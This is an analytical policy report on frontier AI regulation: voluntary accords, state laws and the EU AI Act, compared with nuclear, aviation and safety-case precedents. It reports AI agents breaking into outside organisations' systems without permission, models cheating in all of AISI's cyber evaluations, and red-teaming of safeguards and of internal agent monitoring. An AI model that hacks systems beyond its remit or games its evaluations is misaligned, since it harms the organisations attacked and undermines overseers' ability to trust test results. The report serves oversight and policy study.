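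Ministers reasoned that the danger of a model depends on how people use it. A chatbot poses different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice, and a medical regulator can judge the advice better than a general AI regulator could. The "product, not process" principle for genetic engineering rested on similar reasoning.

The plan suited harms that resembled old ones. An employer whose hiring software rejects women can break discrimination law just as a biased manager can. But a developer can create a hazard while training and testing a model, before anyone has used it. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, it is not obvious which regulator should respond. Ministers recognised that AI cut across regulators' fields. They called the existing rules a "complex patchwork", promised to look for gaps, and expected to give regulators a legal duty later unless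 monitoring showed it was unnecessary.

Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, saw advantages in relying on regulators who know their own sectors, but they were more worried that the government would weaken those regulators to promote innovation.

The UK government changed its position on the most capable models within a year. It founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test them. The following February, in its response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, it accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it did not introduce a bill to create them in its first year in government. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, still needs a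 company's agreement to test its models.

In April 2023, four American agencies used the existing-law argument to warn companies. Their joint statement said that the laws on fraud, discrimination and unfair competition already applied to automated systems. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". She was telling companies to expect prosecution, but the same fact can also be used to tell the public that no new law is needed.

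### Washington's orders of 2025 and 2026

In October 2023, President Biden went beyond existing rules by ordering developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, an order directing officials to undo measures that had followed from Biden's order and to write an action plan. The plan came out in July with a foreword by three of the president's senior advisers, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, who wrote that "the AI race is America's to win".

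Trump's order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws officials considered too burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do it. According to *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy, the proposal would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. Some of the genetic engineering bills of 1977 would also have overridden local rules, but would have replaced them with compulsory national standards.

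The administration treated at least some dangers from AI as not yet covered. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. It encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The order also provides for classified tests of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

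Secrecy is reasonable here because a published test of hacking ability could help hackers. But outsiders then have to trust the government as well as the company. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that the administration should at least publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, since Congress was trying to write rules for the same models.

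### Google's two-part proposal

The same month, Google proposed a "middle way" between too much regulation and none. Walker (2026), the company's president of global affairs, suggested adapting existing laws to the AI products most people use, for example on child safety, copyright and changes in the job market. For frontier models, Google wanted an independent organisation, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, to set safety standards and verify audits.

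The proposal is a concession that existing law may not be enough for the most capable models, which the British ministers of 2023 and some American officials did not admit. Walker compared the proposed body to arrangements in other critical sectors. American stockbrokers, for instance, fund their own regulator, which a federal agency supervises. But brokers that deal with the public have to join, whereas Walker described the AI audits as voluntary. A careless developer, for whom the standards would matter most, could decline.

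### "Hoax", and the laws already in force

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace after AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, answered them at a Politico conference on 16 September. "The hoax is promoting this idea that humanity is going to be extinct," he said, as quoted in White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. Trump also dismissed fears of AI as a hoax.

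Sacks denied the risk of extinction but claimed that other hazards were under control. He said existing regulations already held AI companies responsible for harmful tools, and that any new federal rules had to make sense. He was partly right about existing rules. A company whose product injures people can face lawsuits, and the agencies' 2023 statement still correctly described the law on fraud and discrimination.

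Existing law is harder to apply to the break-ins. The main American law against hacking punishes people who *intentionally* get into a computer without permission. If an agent breaks into a company's servers and nobody told it to, a prosecutor may struggle to find a person with the necessary intent. The victim could still sue the developer for negligence, but would have to show what a careful developer would have done, and there is little agreed practice to cite. Clem Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was broken into by OpenAI's agents, told the same conference that it was "too easy" to blame the agent and conclude that no one was responsible. Scotts's bluegrass exposed a similar gap in the American rules on engineered crops.

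Lawsuits also come only after the harm. This is tolerable when a company can pay for the damage, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. But lawsuits are a poor safeguard against a disaster too large for any company to pay for, which is the kind the company leaders said they feared.

### What six companies promised

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

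*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls that the accord calls for. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
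|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop it from hacking systems in ways nobody intended | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
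| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company acts on them | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The pact carries no penalties for companies that miss its dates, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, a news site, calling the pact "nonbinding", but Trump told reporters it was "morally binding".

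The deadlines also apply only to preparations. The commitments set no date for an auditor to finish, and none of the dated ones includes publishing the auditor's findings. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31, even if it gave the auditor nothing to examine until spring. Each company sets its own "minimum internal standards", so one company's minimum may be much lower than another's.

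The law that the FTC used against GeoCities and Facebook over their privacy promises might still apply. But nobody has tested whether a pledge made at the White House counts as a promise to customers, and the president's appointees run the FTC.

The Accord is still more specific than the White House's 1997 policy on the internet, which set no deadline. Its signatories named the kind of failure that had already occurred. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the measures into law.

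Attendees drew different conclusions about the document. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Trump praised "tremendous self-policing". Amodei's reading fits the text better, because a document that asks companies to build controls is evidence that they had not all built them yet.

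In a new assurance that also came out of the December meeting, the White House said the government had assessed the AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography and found that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted from Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The government probably knows enough to judge this. But the statement could be true even if the discoveries threatened a few important systems now, or many in two years.

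The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and it is also meant to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). In October it commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biological dangers, and the control and accountability of models, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Sacks chairs the council that will produce the study, so he will oversee the advice on one of the main fears, which he has already called a hoax.

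### When a company's own policy becomes law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came into force in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework that covers required subjects, including how the company assesses catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft and uses outside evaluators. It must then follow that framework.

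Suppose a company promises in writing to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, then skips the test to meet a launch date. Before 2026 this would have embarrassed the company, but now California's attorney general can sue, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company copies its Accord pledge to hire an auditor into its California framework, that pledge becomes enforceable too.

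SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This comes close to directly regulating claims that a risk is under control. The good-faith exception probably protects most sincerely optimistic statements, so the ban would have applied to few of the people in the BSE or *Challenger* cases, who mostly believed what they said.

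The company still decides what to promise, including the thresholds, the tests and the amount of risk it will accept. It can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in SB 53 required it to keep one. As with the privacy policies of the 1990s, a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. California at least requires a framework that covers the listed subjects, while federal law never set such a requirement for privacy policies.

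The duty to report incidents also has a gap. Companies must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but losing control of a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury. An agent that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody would count only if it had deceived its developer in a way that pointed to a greater catastrophic risk.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's SB 53 as a way of producing evidence. They argue that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards and lets officials check the results. They say California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since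 joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though its main recommendations would mean more scrutiny of both companies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. A repeated violation can cost $3 million. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the Act close to California's law.

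Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The institute usually opposes heavy regulation, but it calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Most follow a code of practice that names four dangers they must examine: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They write their own risk frameworks and decide what level of risk is acceptable, but must justify that level to the European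 Commission. The Commission can disagree, run its own tests and, as a last resort, restrict a model or order it off the market.

Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a company with $10 billion in sales that is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission gained these enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it has hardly had time to use them. Britain barely enforced its first asbestos rules, which is a reason to wait for the Commission's enforcement record before judging the Act.

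### Why the administration prefers a voluntary pact

The administration's strongest argument is probably about China. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for AI bills, said it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to follow. Vice-president JD Vance objected to a "one-world governance structure" and advised any company building "Frankenstein" to stop, or to build defences against it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that he prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

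The practical reasons are largely the ones officials gave for leaving the internet to industry: companies know their own technology best, and it changes faster than rules can. Companies can also agree faster than legislators. Six rivals agreed to the Accord within weeks of the break-ins, while Congress has been debating a general privacy law for more than 25 years. Companies also want one national set of rules instead of fifty state ones, as they do on privacy, and small firms can least afford the lawyers they would need to follow fifty.

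The critics mainly object that the companies have already been policing themselves, and that this led to the break-ins. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In advising developers to stop building a monster, Vance leaves the decision to them.

*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told New York City's council in October that their companies were racing to build something they did not know how to control. One of them, Jacob Coxon, thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI. People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff, and Coxon's estimate is a judgement that is not based on past cases. But Morgan Dwyer, a current OpenAI representative,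 did not contradict their basic point. When the council's speaker asked for the chance of a catastrophe, Dwyer answered "I don't know", and added that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would stay in control. The Accord does not call for anyone to make that case before training.

Critics disagree about the remedy. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to pause the most advanced research and create a federal agency. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that could require companies to get government approval before launching certain models. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed safety duties, and Guthrie's committee is considering their bill, including whether outsiders should test the models. Support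 for some binding rule therefore extends well beyond those who want a pause.

The argument about China applies to some of these proposals more than others. The United States could lose its lead if it paused and China did not. A duty to publish a framework, report a break-in or tell the truth about risk takes up little of an engineer's time. Government approval falls somewhere between the two, depending mostly on how long officials take.

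### How the case resembles the earlier ones

| | Genetic engineering | Nanotechnology | Internet privacy | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials rely on existing law? | Yes, from 1986 | Yes | Partly, alongside self-regulation | Yes, in Britain in 2023 and in the United States in 2026 |
| What was voluntary? | Safety guidelines, for private companies | Reports to Defra and EPA | Codes and privacy seals | The Accord and early access for officials |
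| Did the developers warn the public? | Yes, the scientists did in 1974 | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, including heads of companies |
| How quickly did the products change? | Over years | Over years | Over months or years | Over months |
| What part did foreign rivals play? | Governments feared losing an industry | A minor one | Officials feared foreign taxes and rules | Officials name China as the reason for restraint |
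| When did binding rules arrive? | Europe in 1990; no general American statute | American reporting rule in 2017 | Europe in 1995; American children's law in 1998 | Europe in 2025; California in 2026 |

Governments have again relied on existing law and started with voluntary measures, almost exactly as in earlier cases. Developers' warnings also have a precedent, since Paul Berg and his colleagues gave one in 1974. But Berg's group had no products to sell, and scientists then lobbied against a law, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI say that they need regulation. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weaker evidence of candour than Amodei's essay, because investors can sue over a danger that a prospectus leaves out, so companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable one.

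Starting with voluntary measures is riskier when a technology changes quickly. During EPA's nine-year wait for a compulsory rule on nanomaterials, the materials that worried people mostly stayed the same. A delay half as long would span many generations of AI models. Lawmakers in California and Brussels tried to address this by requiring each company to keep its own framework up to date, so that the duty would not become outdated when the models change. This also lets companies lower their standards as quickly as they can raise them.

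## What would let outsiders check a claim that a risk is under control?

A company that writes its own safety framework usually also decides what to tell the public about how well it works. Older industries had the same problem, and their remedies included regulators with no duty to promote the industry, written safety arguments, protection for staff who report mistakes, and compulsory insurance. Most of these have existed for decades, long enough for their weaknesses to show, while outside testing of AI models is much newer.

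### A regulator with one job

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator. These tasks conflicted when there was bad news about safety. In 1957 the AEC published a study estimating that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. When scientists updated the study for larger reactors in the mid-1960s, their worst-case estimate rose to about 45,000 deaths. The AEC withheld the update until 1973.

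By then even supporters of nuclear power wanted to divide the agency. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the split to 11 October 1974, when President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and development.

The Act changed the regulator's duties, but most of its staff came from the AEC. Two months after the new agency opened, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged the cables of important safety equipment. The AEC had licensed Browns Ferry, so it would be unfair to blame the NRC for the plant. But after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work.

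Other critics think the NRC became too cautious, because an agency responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for new reactors. The first reactor to go from application to operation entirely under the NRC appears to be one that opened in Georgia in 2023. High building costs explain much of the delay. Still, in 2024 Congress told the NRC to add to its mission statement that it should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

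Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is in a milder version of the AEC's position, because the government department it belongs to also tries to attract AI investment. AISI tests models but does not license them, so it has fewer concessions to offer than the AEC had. Still, a minister courting a company may not welcome AISI's results.

### Safety cases, and the loss of a Nimrod

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator or manufacturer usually writes it, and a regulator or customer decides whether it is convincing.

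A safety case for the refrigerator with flammable coolant would start with a claim, such as "this model is acceptably safe in a home kitchen for 15 years", and list the ways the claim could be false. The main one is that coolant leaks and catches fire. The maker would then argue that leaks are rare, citing pressure tests, and that leaked gas seldom meets a spark, citing tests of the sealed switches.

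Reviewers can find a mistake in a risk estimate when the maker has written down the reasoning. Suppose a refrigerator maker estimates one fire a year for every 10 million refrigerators, because one in 10,000 leaks each year and one leak in 1,000 meets a spark. A reviewer would ask whether the leak and the spark are independent. A hard knock during a house move might crack a pipe and a switch seal together. If that happened in one leak in 100, and always caused a fire, fires would be about 11 times as common.

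Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. No platform disaster on that scale has happened in British waters since, although the industry changed in many other ways too.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, because fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod already had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

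Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister the government asked to investigate, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems, which wrote it, had left 40 per cent of the risks open or poorly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had stopped alarming people, much as O-ring damage had at NASA. The company QinetiQ was supposed to be the independent adviser, but the Review found that it had approved the work without reading BAE's reports. The engineers and crews who used the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

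In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Some cases were so long that hardly anyone could follow them. Many authors set out to show that the equipment was safe and never looked hard for ways it might not be. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the procedure and paid little attention to whether the argument was right. He added that a former railway inspector had told the inquiry into the fatal Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that audits "tended to chase paper trails".

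He still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted the Ministry of Defence to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, and have the people who fly and repair the aircraft play a major role in writing them. That advice is hard to apply to AI. Aircrews know the aircraft and may die if the safety case is wrong, whereas most of the people an AI model could harm don't work at the company that built it.

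### Reports that protect the person reporting

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting mistakes in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the following year the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which had no power to punish them. In the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes they make or see to NASA. Analysts there read each report, sometimes telephone for details, remove anything that could identify the sender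 and add what remains to a public database.

The FAA has promised not to punish people on the basis of reports sent to NASA. Someone who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension even if the FAA finds out some other way. The promise does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt.

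The reports cannot show how often something goes wrong, because filing them is optional. If reports of runway mix-ups double, pilots may be making more mistakes or may be more willing to admit them. Somebody also has to act on the information. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA already had records of 85 times in a little over three years when helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there.

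California's SB 53 protects certain AI company employees who warn of catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. This helps employees who want to accuse their company, but an engineer who has made an embarrassing mistake that engineers at a rival are about to repeat needs a reporting system more like aviation's. AI developers do not appear to have one. AISI set a useful example in 2026 by publishing a report on its own cyber test, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

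### What insurers would not cover

Insurers lose money if a risk is larger than a company says, so their prices can be a check on its claim. If an accident would cost $10 billion and its chance is one in a million a year, as regulators' models once implied for a large release from a reactor, the average loss is $10,000 a year. At the rate observed by 2011, one in 4,000, it is $2.5 million. An insurer who used the models' estimate would charge much less than one who used the observed rate.

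American nuclear companies never had to find out what full insurance would cost. In the 1950s private insurers together offered $60 million per plant, an exceptional sum at the time, but the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 study estimated worst-case property damage at $7 billion. Companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. It added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, 8 per cent of the study's estimate.

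The private layer of nuclear insurance is still small. The law student Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that private insurers cover a nuclear site for $500 million, while a single commercial aircraft is insured for $750 million to $2 billion. Reactor owners must now jointly contribute more after an accident, bringing the total to about $16 billion. TEPCO's costs after Fukushima were estimated at $120 billion.

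The insurers' reluctance does not prove that reactors are dangerous, though opponents of nuclear power often treat it as proof. An insurer must be able to pay a claim at any time, and keeping $10 billion available at 5 per cent a year costs $500 million annually, far more than the average loss on either estimate. Spreading that money over many reactors helps, but one accident could lead regulators to close them all. Insurers also had almost no accidents from which to calculate a price. Their reluctance does show that they faced uncertainty, which weakens any claim that the risk was well understood.

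Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the liability cap was worth about $22 million a year per reactor to the owners. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million.

Shana Mansbach of Fathom, a think tank that promotes independent verification, told a panel in February 2026 that insurers were refusing to cover AI products, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). Even if insurers started covering them, they might not know much about extreme risks. Thomas points out that cyber insurers took decades to reduce their customers' risks, mostly by requiring familiar precautions such as prompt software updates.

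### Letting outsiders run the tests

In April 2026 AISI reported that a model from Anthropic had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said it could not "say for sure" whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for three OpenAI models. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

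| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row make a true success rate below about 78 per cent unlikely (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), but only on AISI's network, which had no staff watching for intruders, as a real company might. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

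The results support OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber ability. A model gets that rating if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. An earlier test by the security firm Irregular was less clear. In the firm's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. Both results can be right, since the tests used different targets, but someone who had read only Irregular's could have underestimated the model.

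AISI's test is good evidence partly because it could have come out differently. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the network was not simply easy. But the test confirmed a company's warning, and the public more urgently needs a tester that will contradict a company's reassurance. AISI can test only with a company's consent, which gives it a reason to be tactful.

AISI also switched off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the models to attack people, so the test measured the hazard but does not show how well those safeguards work. Other AISI tests do address that. Stephen Clare, co-lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told the February panel that at the start of 2025 AISI could find a general way round a new model's safeguards in minutes, while the latest models were taking seven to ten hours. This is a large improvement, but a skilled criminal group could spend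 ten hours on the task.

A company can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. In 2024, AISI published a template for safety cases that make this argument about hacking. OpenAI can no longer make that argument for the Astra models, so it has to show that the safeguards hold. This is harder because someone may always find a new way around them.

Access matters inside companies as well. OpenAI gave two outside researchers, Rein and Kaufman, deep access for three weeks, and they reported weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

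Late publication limits what the public gains from such work. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November but published the results about two weeks after the model became available. Good tests also become outdated quickly. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Each run cost at most a few hundred dollars, so the main expense is paying skilled people to build the next network. In July 2026 AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers must check how a model got its result as well as whether it succeeded.

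### Giving voluntary schemes an end date

In 1997 the White House promised to reconsider its policy on internet privacy, but it set no deadline. A deadline would have forced it to make a decision.

A deadline works best if missing it has a definite consequence. In 1984 Congress wanted to stop companies from burying untreated hazardous waste, but doubted that EPA would write the treatment standards in time. It passed a law that would ban burying any listed waste that had no standard by its deadline, with the last deadline in May 1990. Companies that might otherwise have tried to delay the standards now needed them, and EPA finished them around the last deadline.

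Lawmakers can also postpone a deadline. Congress originally set the Price-Anderson Act to expire after ten years, hoping that insurers would by then have enough experience to manage without it. It has renewed the Act several times, most recently until 2065. The fallback rule can also be hard to write well, because lawmakers must write it before they know much about the technology. A ban on burying untreated waste was easy to define, but a rule for AI models that do not exist yet is harder to get right, though a simple fallback, such as no release without a published outside test, would avoid some of the difficulty.

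### Industry bodies under government supervision

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body for frontier AI. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, taking part would be voluntary at first, then compulsory for any model released in the United States once the process had proved itself. The requirement that the process prove itself is nearly as vague as the White House's 1997 promise.

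The model is FINRA, the regulator that American stockbrokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. It has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion. It can fine brokers or ban them for life. Its minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

Thomas wants Congress to create a similar body and require the largest AI developers to join. His main argument is that no company would then lose business by being careful, because its rivals would have to follow the same rules. Legal backing would also let the companies agree on standards without breaking competition law. Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause, and mandatory membership would remove that difficulty, at least with American rivals.

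The obvious danger is capture, in which the industry comes to control its regulator. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at the customers' expense. The SEC then required the dealers' own association, which was responsible for policing the market, to have more people from outside the industry on its board. Thomas expects an AI body with about a dozen members to be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. That may be so, but each member would be much more powerful than a typical broker and could hire away its inspectors.

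Nguyen and colleagues compare the funding problem to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms selling bonds paid the agencies that rated them. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep industry money out of writing the standards. They also want multi-year agreements that cover both funding and access to models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements.

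Secrecy is harder to remove. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings could help attackers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest public ratings, confidential findings for the company and classified details for the government. The American nuclear industry keeps its safety grades confidential. After Three Mile Island, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors grade each plant. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s, and many people in the industry give the institute some of the credit. But people living near a plant cannot look up its grade.

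Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, which already spend billions of dollars on computing. It would matter more if the rules also covered small companies. Skilled testers are also scarce, however much a company is willing to pay.

The objection I find hardest to answer is that audits may reassure people without teaching them anything about the risk. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) warns that voluntary technical standards could offer "the appearance of accountability but without substance". Compulsory standards could have the same flaw if nobody knows how to measure the danger. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the science of testing frontier models is immature. They recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model at one moment soon goes out of date. But the Nimrod's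 auditors examined processes too, so certifying them may not answer the objection.

How much an audit lets outsiders check depends on what the auditor is allowed to do. Suppose a company says its staff will notice and stop an AI agent that tries to break out of a test. An auditor could read the policy and confirm that someone has signed it. Or the auditor could secretly stage a breakout, see how long the staff take to react, and publish the result. A contract for either kind of audit would meet the White House Accord's 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor.
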